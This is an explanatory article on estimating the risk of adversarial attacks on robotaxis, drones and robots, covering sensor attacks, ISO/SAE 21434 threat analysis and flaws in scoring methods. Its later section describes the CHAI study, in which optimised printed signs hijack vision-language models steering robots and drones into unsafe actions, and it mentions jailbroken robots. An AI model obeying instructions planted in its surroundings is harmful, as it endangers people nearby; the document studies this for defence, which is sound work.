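# Assessing the risk of unanticipated adversarial attacks on autonomous vehicles and robots

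## Autonomous systems, adversarial attacks and what a risk estimate contains

An autonomous system is a vehicle, drone or robot that senses its surroundings, decides and acts without moment-to-moment human control. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the system behave in a way its operator does not want, with or without breaking into any software. Examples include shining a laser at a car's sensors and stealing the password to its update server. Before such a system is used in public, the operator, an insurer or a regulator usually wants an estimate of the risk from attacks. The assessor starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which channels they could use.

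An attack is unanticipated when the threat model in use did not include it, even if other people had known of it for years. Such attacks are hard to assess because people cannot test an attack they have not thought of.

### One robotaxi, from sensors to fleet software

A robotaxi (driverless taxi) has nearly all the parts that matter in other autonomous systems. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is a convenient example because it has published a lot about its cars. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidar units (which measure distance by timing laser pulses), six radars and a set of outside microphones, with overlapping views up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). The microphones pick up sirens and railroad crossings, according to Future Transport-News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth generation driver*. These sensors all take in light, radio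 waves or sound from a public street, so anyone on the street can put something in front of them.

The effort an attack takes depends on the sensor. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) report that attacking a camera requires only a line of sight and perhaps a printed patch, while lidar requires a calibrated laser and radar requires programmable radio equipment. Manufacturers also install different sensors, so an attack that works on one company's car may target a sensor that another's lacks. Tesla's cars, for example, have eight to eleven exterior cameras and no lidar.

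Perception software, mostly neural networks, turns the raw readings into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels such as "pedestrian". Where a car has several types of sensor, the software also has to combine them, a step that engineers call sensor fusion. Early fusion merges the raw data before anything has identified an object. Late fusion lets each sensor's software reach its own result and then compares the results. Gupta and Passerone note that early merging lets a disturbance in one sensor spread into the shared picture, while separate results are easier to check against each other. Fusion ought to make deception harder, and often it does. But the rules for settling disagreements between sensors are one more thing to attack, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, point out. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research.)

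Localisation is the process of estimating where the car is, often to within centimetres. It usually combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and a detailed map. Automotive Dive reports that Waymo's cars match the map against live sensor data. An attacker can interfere with localisation by transmitting false satellite signals, which is known as GPS spoofing. This probably matters more for a drone that relies on satellite positioning than for a car that can also match its surroundings to a map.

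Planning software then predicts where other road users will go and chooses a path. An outsider can change this plan without deceiving the software, by stepping into the road, because the car has to yield to people. A crowd that has learned this can hold a car in place for as long as it likes. Control software converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands. An attacker can affect this stage through errors in earlier stages, or directly, by putting false messages on the car's internal network.

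Khan and colleagues describe the chain as resting on trust, because each module relies on the output of the one before it. A false object in perception can therefore make the vehicle brake. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, traced how errors travel through the chain in 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, and stress that fooling one component does not guarantee harm. Their example is a fake vehicle created by interfering with lidar. To cause hard braking directly, the fake has to appear very close to the car, and placing one within five metres is difficult against modern sensors. They judge another route more feasible, in which a fake moving vehicle appears farther away and persists long enough for the prediction software to extrapolate a collision.

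Two further parts lie outside the car. The first is a staff of remote operators. Waymo has about 70 on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The driving software sends them a question when it needs help, and it can reject the answer. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven said their software would ignore dangerous advice. The investigation also cites a federal inquiry into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote operator had supplied wrong information.

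No attacker was involved in that incident, but it shows that bad advice can get through to the car. An attacker might try to cause bad advice by deceiving the human adviser through the car's own cameras, or might cut the connection. Several companies design their cars to pull over when the connection fails, which is sensible but also means that an attacker could stop the car by cutting the connection.

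Cars in a fleet run largely the same software and receive updates from the same source. Waymo issued two recalls on one day in November 2026, and each appeared to cover all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A company can repair a shared fault in every car at once, but an attack that works on one car will probably work on the others too. Someone who gained control of the update channel would not need to approach a car at all. Robots have similar dependencies. In a *SoK* on robots that run on large AI models, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) list cloud services, telemetry and software suppliers among the places where risk can enter.

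### The vocabulary of attack

A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an outsider can influence it. The robotaxi's attack surface extends from the camera lens to the supplier of a software library. Assessors often divide the surface into formal categories. Gupta and Passerone, who consider only the vision system, use three: the data that engineers train and test with, the trained models, and the inputs that arrive while the car is driving. In their threat model, they also sort attackers by access. An attacker with physical access can alter objects near the car or interfere with its exposed sensors, one with remote access can manipulate signals or messages, and one with privileged access can change stored data, software or settings. They judge each attack by the access it requires, without assuming that one attacker has all three kinds. They treat fog and rain as conditions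 that can strengthen or hide an attack, not as attacks themselves.

An adversarial example is narrower than an adversarial attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a trained model misclassify or misbehave. Gupta and Passerone recount an experiment in which sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier identify it as an 80 km/h sign. The lit sign is an adversarial example, and setting it up beside a road to make a car speed would be an adversarial attack. A crowd boxing in a robotaxi is also carrying out an attack, but without an adversarial example, since the perception software has identified every person correctly.

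Vassilev and colleagues also classify attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the machine-learning system, including its training data and model design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst case. An attacker on the pavement is much closer to the black-box end, but can watch all day for free how robotaxis react to cones, cyclists and hand signals. If the car is on general sale, the attacker can also buy one and experiment in private.

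### Attacks, failures and misjudgements

Security deals with people who intend harm. Two neighbouring fields deal with harm that nobody intends, and they have their own methods and standards.

Functional safety deals with parts that fail, such as a dead sensor, a leaking brake line or a chip that returns the wrong value. The usual remedy is a spare, and Waymo's cars have backup steering and braking. The other field, safety of the intended functionality, covers systems that do harm while every part works as designed, because the design does not cope with the situation. The November recalls belong to this second field. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Rivers reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. No part had failed in these incidents, and nobody had attacked the cars. AFP's *Waymo pulls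 self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that California banned the cars from its freeways and that the company then restricted freeway driving across the country. The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled them to.

An attacker's intent changes how risk should be calculated. Suppose two sensors fail independently, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. Both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours, which a designer can reasonably find reassuring. But that figure doesn't apply when someone sets out to blind both sensors at once, because the failures are no longer independent. An attacker can also choose the most dangerous junction and moment, and repeat an attack that worked.

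Accidental failures are easier to separate from attacks by their causes than by the weaknesses involved. Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws that cause trouble without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, out of their taxonomy, which is reasonable for a textbook of attacks. An assessor can't exclude these flaws, because a car that misjudges a closed lane by accident may misjudge it again when someone arranges the scene on purpose, and anyone can learn where to look from a public recall notice.

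### Three factors of risk

Vassilev and colleagues take risk to measure two things: how far a possible event threatens a system, and how severe the outcome would be. For attacks it helps to split the threat in two, since whether anyone tries and whether the attempt works are separate matters. That gives three factors for any one attack over a stated period:

risk = attempt probability × chance of success if attempted × harm if it succeeds

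The attempt probability is the chance that someone tries the attack in that period. If many attempts are likely, the estimate uses the expected number of attempts instead. In an invented example, if the chance that someone tries a certain attack in one city in a year is 1 in 10, one attempt in five works, and a success costs $500,000 on average, the risk is 0.1 × 0.2 × $500,000, or $10,000 a year. Adding up the results for every attack in the threat model gives a total. Some security specialists object to multiplying the factors, chiefly because attackers respond to defences. Separating the three factors is useful even without multiplying them, because they rest on very different evidence.

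The chance of success is the only part of a risk estimate that experiments can measure. A team carries out the attack many times under stated conditions, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. That rate applies to those conditions, and how far it carries over to a busy road is a separate problem.

Harm is partly measurable. Crash records, braking distances and simulation are fairly informative about what happens when one car brakes hard or misses a stop sign, but much less so about the same attack on several hundred cars with identical software in one afternoon.

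Laboratory tests can't measure the probability that someone will attempt an attack. It depends on what potential attackers want, which attacks they have heard of and whether they expect to get caught, and records of past attempts include only the ones somebody noticed. In the invented example, changing this probability from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 cuts the annual risk from $10,000 to $100, and an assessor might have no good evidence for preferring either figure. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, avoids the problem by having assessors grade how easy an attack is to carry out.

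An attack missing from the threat model has no value for any of the three factors, so it adds nothing to the total, as if its risk were zero. Residual risk, the risk that remains after all the chosen defences are in place, includes such attacks, so a total based only on listed attacks understates it by an unknown amount.

### Three kinds of unanticipated attack

Some unanticipated attacks are old techniques that the assessors of a particular system left out. GPS spoofing is a likely example. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, put it among the classic attacks that researchers have studied extensively and for which industry has fairly mature defences. Gupta and Passerone's list of sensors to protect contains only cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors, which is correct for a study of vision. But a team that used the list for a whole car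 would overlook false satellite signals, and would be surprised by an attack it could have anticipated by reading more widely.

In other cases, a familiar technique reaches the system through an unexpected channel. Chatbot users have long known about jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get a language model past its restrictions. Once robot makers began using language models to plan a machine's actions, jailbreaks could affect what the machine physically did. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers jailbroke a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, and a four-legged one, the Unitree Go2, into harmful behaviour. Text printed on a sign in front of a robot's camera can be another such channel. A robotics team whose threat model dealt with sensors and radio links had less reason to expect these attacks than a specialist in chatbots.

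Some attack techniques are new to everyone. Khan and colleagues devised one for their survey that combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar returns. Both sensors then report the same nonexistent object, so a check that compares them finds agreement. They have shown this only in simulation, so its chance of success against a real car on the road is unknown. A literature review could not have listed this technique before they devised it, and there is no reason to think it was the last one left to find. Zhang and colleagues worked through the published attacks stage by stage, found 12 routes that earlier work had overlooked, and confirmed several of them with small experiments.

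## Rating the attacks that are already on the list

Once a threat model lists attacks, the assessor has to decide which to deal with first. Carmakers do this with a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which grades each attack by how much harm it could do and how easy it would be to carry out. The procedure comes from ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which covers the electronics and software of road vehicles in series production. The standard does not cover prototypes, drones, robots or the servers behind a fleet, although a manufacturer may consider the servers as well.

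The law requires many manufacturers to assess risk. Under *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), an approval authority must refuse a vehicle type if the manufacturer has not carried out an "exhaustive risk assessment". The regulation does not prescribe TARA by name, and it mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. In practice, though, manufacturers use the standard to show that they comply.

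### From an asset to an attack path

A TARA starts with assets, which are the functions, parts or data worth protecting. For each asset, the assessor asks what would happen to road users if an attacker could read it, alter it or make it unavailable. The answer is called a damage scenario. A threat scenario is a possible cause of that damage, and an attack path is the series of actions an attacker would take to carry out the threat scenario.

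*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) gives an example in which the asset is the data sent to a car's brakes. The damage scenario is a collision after the car brakes fully at high speed for no reason. The threat scenario is that someone sends forged messages to the brake controller. An attack path would also describe how the attacker gets onto the car's internal network.

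Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* that one damage scenario can have several threat scenarios, each with several attack paths. They put the number of electronic control units in a vehicle at around 140 to 200, so the number of possible paths grows quickly.

To find threat scenarios, a team can ask experts from different fields or work through a checklist. A common checklist is STRIDE, which takes its name from the initials of six kinds of threat:

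- spoofing, or pretending to be someone or something else, such as a navigation satellite
- tampering, or changing data or code without permission
- repudiation, or being able to deny an action afterwards, for example by erasing the car's logs
- information disclosure, or obtaining private data such as a passenger's route
- denial of service, or making something unavailable, perhaps by flooding the internal network with messages
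- elevation of privilege, or gaining more control than one's role allows, as when someone gets from the entertainment system to the steering

In *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025) applied STRIDE to the main driving computer of a driverless public transport vehicle. They drew a diagram of the data flowing in and out of the computer, and a Microsoft tool generated 550 threats from it. After removing duplicates and threats that existing defences could handle, they had 40 threat scenarios. The tool examines only what is in the diagram, which includes passengers, developers, maintenance staff and other users of the service, but no pedestrians. It therefore has no basis for generating a threat in which a crowd blocks the road.

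Regulation 155 has its own list of 30 numbered threats in seven groups. The groups cover back-end servers, communication channels, software updates, human mistakes that help an attacker, external connections, the vehicle's data and code, and other weaknesses such as short encryption keys. Most of the entries concern networks and software. The list also includes false satellite signals and interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. Its example of falsified sensor data is a magnet that disrupts a gearbox sensor. No entry mentions an altered road sign, a sticker or a crowd.

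The remedies in the regulation have a similar emphasis. The vehicle must verify that the messages it receives are authentic and unaltered, to protect against false ones. A car can do this by checking a message's digital signature, but it can't verify a road sign this way because the light from the sign carries no signature.

Manufacturers must consider every threat on the list "as well as any other relevant risk". That phrase legally covers attacks missing from the list, but it doesn't help anyone think of them. Once someone has thought of an attack, a TARA can usually accommodate it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), for instance, starts with the known limitations of neural networks and works out which threats they create. It rates adversarial attacks on sensor data as high risk. It also considers attackers who overload the perception software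 so that the car brakes or steers too late.

### Grading harm and effort

Assessors grade each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, with separate grades for safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences. The grades measure the effect on road users, so they exclude the manufacturer's own financial losses.

They also give each attack path an attack feasibility rating of High, Medium, Low or Very low, based on how easy it is to carry out. If the attacker has a choice of paths, the easiest one determines the rating. For a path with several necessary steps, Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe a rule from an older method, EVITA, in which the hardest step determines the rating.

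The standard recommends three ways to set the grade. One gives a higher rating the farther away an attacker can be. Another uses the part of CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws, that multiplies four numbers for remoteness, complexity, required privileges and the need for a user's involvement. The most detailed, the attack-potential method, adds up points for five kinds of effort, so a high total means a difficult attack.

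| Factor | Points, from least to most effort |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 10, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item or component | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

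The points and level names follow *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, by Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, which gives longer durations for the same elapsed-time points. The durations above are those Abouelnaga and Jakobs list for EVITA.

A total of 0 to 13 points gives High feasibility, 14 to 19 Medium, 20 to 24 Low, and 25 or more Very low. The High band is wide. An attack that requires a strictly confidential document would score 11 and still count as High if an untrained person with ordinary tools could carry it out in an afternoon. Elapsed time is the only factor that can move an attack out of the High band by itself.

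The three methods can produce very different ratings for attacks from the roadside. Propping up a printed picture of a pedestrian requires no training, secrets or special equipment, so the attack would score close to zero points under the attack-potential method and be rated High. Under the distance method, it would probably get a low rating because the attacker has to be near the car. ISO/SAE put their scoring guidelines in an annex that is only informative, so the manufacturer can choose which method to use.

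A matrix then combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. A severe impact gives 5 if feasibility is High and 3 if it is Low. A negligible impact gives 1 even for an easy attack. In the version that *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) adapts from the standard, the value rises with feasibility from 1 to 4 for a major impact and from 1 to 3 for a moderate one. The manufacturer uses this value to decide whether to avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with a defence, share it with another party or accept it.

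### One lane-keeping attack with two ratings

The feasibility rating depends heavily on what the assessor thinks the attacker needs. Ud din and Ahmed of Ohio State University rated two versions of one attack in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026). The attack targets a lane-keeping system, in which a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the lane and sends the reading over the car's internal network to a steering controller. The attacker already has access to that network and can replace the reading with a false one. The controller then steers to correct an error that doesn't exist, and the car leaves its lane while its reported position looks normal.

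Detectors on the network learn what normal readings look like, so they easily catch crude forgeries. To avoid detection, false readings must change as real ones would. Much of the earlier research assumed that attackers needed confidential design data to achieve this, such as the manufacturer's model of how the car moves and the settings of the software that estimates its position. The new version of the attack uses none of that data and learns the normal pattern from recorded network traffic.

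The researchers tested both versions in simulation, on a 380 kg electric vehicle that changed lanes at about 20 km/h. Both pushed the car 1.25 metres off course, beyond the lane edge 0.9 metres from the centre. The car stayed outside its lane for 9.20 seconds when the attack used design data and 9.21 seconds when it used recorded traffic alone.

Although the physical effect was practically the same, the attack-potential scores were far apart:

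| Factor | With design data | With recorded traffic only |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 1 |
| Specialist expertise | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 (Low feasibility) | 8 (High feasibility) |

Seven of the 13 points of difference arise because the attacker no longer needs secret knowledge. The other six arise because the attacker needs less preparation time and expertise. Since the impact is severe in both versions, the risk value rises from 3 to 5.

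Both ratings are for the same car, but an assessor who knew only the version with design data would have recorded a 3 in good faith and might have decided that other risks were more urgent. A feasibility rating therefore reflects the easiest method the assessor knows about, and an attacker may know an easier one. Ratings also go out of date as attacks become easier to carry out.

The study also reveals a problem with the risk value itself. For comparison, the researchers tried cruder attacks that sent random readings, replayed old ones, froze the reading or withheld it. They used seven monitors to detect attacks: five machine-learning detectors, a statistical check on the position estimate and a simple check for missing messages. They set each monitor's threshold to raise a false alarm on 1% of normal readings.

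| Attack | Highest alarm rate of any monitor | Feasibility | Standard risk value | Corrected risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, from recorded traffic | 2.4% | High | 5 | 4.91 |
| Hidden, with design data | 2.2% | Low | 3 | 2.96 |
| Frozen reading | 66.2% | High | 5 | 2.35 |
| Replayed readings | 79.2% | High | 5 | 1.83 |
| Random readings | 99.9% | High | 5 | 1.01 |
| Withheld readings | 100% | High | 5 | 1.00 |

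The hidden attack from recorded traffic scores 5 on the standard matrix, as do four attacks that at least one monitor flagged most of the time. None of the five attack-potential factors covers whether the car's own detectors would flag an attack.

The last column shows the correction that ud din and Ahmed propose. The standard offers a formula as an alternative to the matrix, R = 1 + I × F, where I and F are numerical values for impact and feasibility. They add a third term:

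R = 1 + I × F × E

The risk value is 1 + I × F × E, where E is the share of attacked readings that the best monitor misses. For a severe impact and High feasibility, I × F is 4. The best monitor flags 79.2% of the replayed readings, so E is 0.208 and the risk value falls to 1 + 4 × 0.208, or 1.83. For the hidden attack from recorded traffic, E is about 0.98 and the risk value stays close to 5.

The correction is a reasonable way to rank attacks, but E is a rough measure of detection. The simulation takes 1,000 readings a second, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means about ten false alarms a second from each monitor. No operator could respond to each one, so a working system would have to combine the alarms before acting. With alarms combined, a detector that flags two-thirds of frozen readings would catch that attack almost immediately, yet the formula counts the attack as one-third undetected.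 The hidden attack might also be easier to detect than it appears, because its alarm rate of 2.4% is more than twice the normal rate, and a defender who counted alarms over several seconds might see the difference.

An alarm alone does not keep the car in its lane. The car also needs a safe response that starts in time, which E does not measure. These results come from three simulated runs of one manoeuvre, so they do not show how well such an attack would work on a commercial car.

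### How much depends on the assessor

The window of opportunity got 4 points in both versions of the lane-keeping attack because the attacker has to record normal traffic and then stay in a position to alter one signal. Another analyst might consider that access difficult to get and give it 10 points, which would raise the total for the recorded-traffic version from 8 to 14 and lower its feasibility from High to Medium.

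*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) summarises several criticisms of the method from people who work with it. Greiner and colleagues report that it produces inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality, and that analysts understand the window of opportunity factor in particular very differently. Kamtam and colleagues object that this factor does not distinguish remote attacks from physical ones. Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving, conclude that no single value can express the attacker's effort.

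Smart-card certification offers a partial remedy. Its assessors score the effort of devising and demonstrating an attack separately from the effort of repeating it on a second card once the method is known. ISO/SAE 21434 uses a single total, which can describe only one of these efforts. Separate scores would be very useful for a robotaxi fleet, where an attack might take experts six months to develop but take someone without expertise ten minutes to repeat on any of several thousand identical cars.

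Different rating methods can give different grades even when the inputs are the same. HEAVENS, another method popular in the industry, uses four of the five factors and leaves out elapsed time. Röttgermann and colleagues compared it with the attack-potential method for all 256 combinations of those four factors, estimating the missing time from the other scores. The grades matched in 189 cases. HEAVENS gave a higher feasibility in 55 cases and a lower one in 12, and never differed by more than one grade. They find this agreement very convincing, and it may well be good enough for their purpose of justifying the use of HEAVENS under the standard. But about a quarter of the grades still change with the choice of method, even if experts agree on the inputs.

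Benyahya and colleagues say that six of the seven steps in a TARA depend on expert opinion. They propose reporting an objectivity index next to each risk. The index is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1: the experts' certainty, the extent of peer review, the use of measurable tools, and impartiality. The idea is reasonable, but the experts assign these numbers themselves, so an overconfident expert will probably score high on certainty.

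### A score for physical attacks on perception

TARA developed around in-vehicle networks and software. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), a University of California report, covers attacks that reach a car through its sensors. It reviews 56 research papers from 2017 to 2023 and sorts the attacks into eight types.

Chakraborty and Chen score daily-life risk, the likelihood that an attacker will use a given type of attack in real life, because a high success rate in the laboratory doesn't make an attack likely on the street. Laser attacks, for example, work well in experiments, but the apparatus can cost around $10,000, is hard to carry, and is visible to everyone nearby. Daily-life risk corresponds roughly to the attempt probability and doesn't account for harm.

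They identify seven metrics that could influence an attacker and use three of them in a first trial: the attack's ease of deployment, stealth and cost. They give each metric a value of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, where 1 is best for the attacker, and multiply the three values to get the attack's score.

| Type of attack | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Low cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a road object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
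| Patch or sticker on an object | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage over a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

This ranking is plausible. A printed picture of a pedestrian is cheap and can pass for an advertisement, while a patch's noisy pattern looks a little suspicious. Chakraborty and Chen recommend that developers and policymakers focus on the top three types.

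Third place is less certain than the first two because it depends on the values 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which the authors acknowledge are subjective. If the three levels were worth 1, 0.5 and 0.3 instead, which preserves their order, camouflage would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and the 3D object would score 1 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Camouflage would then fall to fourth, behind the 3D object. The rest of the ranking is the same for any values that preserve the order of the levels, as long as all three metrics use the same set. The printed image stays first, the patch stays second, and the last four types keep their order.

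### Why these scores are not probabilities

Chakraborty and Chen write their score as a probability, P(A | R₁, R₂, R₃), that an attacker uses attack A given its ratings on the three metrics. The printed image's score of 1 would then mean that someone is certain to use the attack, but the place and period are unspecified. The lowest possible score is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 0.04, so the method cannot represent an attack that has a one-in-a-million chance. Chakraborty and Chen say that finding the actual values would require a user study. They also maintain that their subjective values accurately reflect the underlying property, because a higher value goes with a greater likelihood of use. If that is right, the scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank attacks without showing how far apart they are.

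The multiplication is a separate problem, and better inputs would not solve it. Chakraborty and Chen argue that, because the metrics are independent, the combined probability is the product of the individual ones:

P(A | R₁, R₂, R₃) = P(A | R₁) × P(A | R₂) × P(A | R₃)

This is not the rule for combining independent evidence. The correct rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives

P(A | R₁, R₂, R₃) = P(A) × P(R₁, R₂, R₃ | A) / P(R₁, R₂, R₃)

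Here P(A) is the base rate, the probability that an attacker uses the attack before we know anything about its ratings. Suppose the metrics are independent, both in general and among the cases in which someone does use the attack. Then the probabilities of the three ratings together split into separate ones:

P(A | R₁, R₂, R₃) = P(A) × [P(R₁ | A) / P(R₁)] × [P(R₂ | A) / P(R₂)] × [P(R₃ | A) / P(R₃)]

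By Bayes' theorem again, each ratio P(Rᵢ | A) / P(Rᵢ) equals P(A | Rᵢ) / P(A). Substituting these puts P(A) on top once and underneath three times, which leaves

P(A | R₁, R₂, R₃) = P(A | R₁) × P(A | R₂) × P(A | R₃) / P(A)²

With n metrics, the divisor is P(A) to the power n − 1. The formula in the report leaves this division out.

The omission matters a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose the base rate is 1%, and each of three favourable ratings would alone raise it to 2%. Each rating doubles the probability, so together they should multiply it by eight, to 8%. The correct formula gives this result: 0.02³ / 0.01² = 0.08. The plain product gives 0.000008, which is less than a thousandth of the base rate, even though all three ratings make the attack more likely.

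Another useful test is to add a metric that has no bearing on the attacker's choice, which should leave the probability unchanged. With the correct formula it does, because the extra factor of P(A) in the numerator cancels the extra one in the denominator. Without the division, every additional metric lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. Chakraborty and Chen plan to add their four remaining metrics. If they kept the same values, the lowest possible score would drop from 1/27 to 1/2,187, even though attackers' plans had not changed.

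Restoring the missing division would not turn the scores into valid probabilities, because the inputs were not probabilities. With a base rate of 10%, the printed image would score 1 / 0.1², or 100, and a probability cannot exceed 1. The independence assumption is also doubtful. A bulky laser rig is expensive, awkward to deploy and conspicuous for much the same reasons, so multiplying penalises it three times. If all eight types have the same base rate, the missing division does not affect their ranking, because it would divide every score by the same number.

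TARA scores are easy to misread in a similar way. ISO/SAE define risk in terms of feasibility and impact, so an easy attack that nobody wants to carry out still gets a High feasibility rating. Yet Abouelnaga and Jakobs call feasibility the "likelihood" of the attack path. A reader could easily take a risk value of 4 to mean twice the risk of a 2, or add up the values for a whole vehicle and compare the total with another's. The scale doesn't support either calculation. A manufacturer can use it to decide which attack to deal with first, but not to predict how many incidents will happen next year.

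Both methods, like any total of listed attacks, give no score to an unlisted attack. Automated tools have the same limitation. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling*, for example, takes its feasibility ratings from CAPEC, a public catalogue of known attack patterns, which has no entry for a new attack. An unlisted attack is also less likely to come up in testing, because Regulation 155 directs approval authorities to focus their tests on the risks the manufacturer rated as high.

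## Widening the threat model beyond standard categories

Thinking of an attack is harder than rating it. In several recent experiments and street incidents, people changed what a car, drone or robot did without breaking into any software. The standard checklists would have done little to help an assessor foresee these attacks, but the cases suggest where to look for others.

### Printed signs that robots obey

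Some robots use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. These models take in images and text and answer in words, so a robot that uses one can read road signs, as well as signs someone has written to manipulate it. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether such signs could take over a robot's decisions. The idea came from a student in a security course, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

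The attacker in this study can place a sign where the robot's cameras will see it, but never touches the robot or its software. The attacker knows the robot's task and the standing instructions its maker gave the robot's AI model, but not how the model works inside. The researchers had another language model suggest wordings for the sign, then searched for colours that made the target model comply more often. They designed each sign using one set of images and tested it on images they had held back.

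They chose three tasks. In the first, a drone looks for a police car, and the attacker labels a civilian car to attract it. In the second, the sign tells a car to do something unsafe in a situation such as pedestrians on a crossing. In the third, a drone has to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the sign is on the crowded one. The table gives the share of held-out images for which the model chose what the attacker wanted.

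| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |

GPT-4o's results were almost the same, at 92%, 82% and 73%, on the images the researchers had used to design the signs. In the driving task, InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even with no sign in view, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

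The team also tested a small robot car with printed signs in a university building. They parked a second robot in its way, so the right decision was to stop. GPT-4o, which controlled the car, decided to go forward in 88% of tests with the sign on the other robot and 93% with the sign off to the side, compared with 4% with no sign. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the car could hit something but still concluded from the sign that it was safe to proceed. In a flight simulator, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted a drone to a roof covered in debris in 92% of runs.

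Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain colours worked about 26% of the time, while badly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6% of the time. Combining well-chosen words with optimised colours raised this to 73%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are not estimates of how often current robots fail. But better models have not necessarily solved the problem. Burbano and colleagues think the signs carried over to new scenes better with GPT-4o than with InternVL2.5 because GPT-4o is better at reading.

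An assessor who already knew about this attack could classify it as spoofing in STRIDE, since the sign is made to look like a legitimate instruction, but anticipating it is harder. An analyst using a data-flow diagram would see that the camera sends images to the model and ask who could forge or block them. Here the images are genuine, and the attack works because the model treats part of the scene as an instruction.

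The obvious defences also have drawbacks. A household robot could accept instructions only from people it recognises, but a car has to obey road workers it has no record of. A car that ignored all text would lose one of the abilities its makers wanted from a vision-language model. Burbano and colleagues argue that the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and its task, a capability that is much harder to build than a filter.

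### Stripes and tape

A stereo camera estimates distance with two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. Nearer objects shift more:

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses / shift

A hypothetical stereo camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.12 metres between its lenses. A car 10 metres ahead shifts by 12 pixels between the two images. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the image, shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels all match well because each stripe looks like its neighbours. These shifts correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres.

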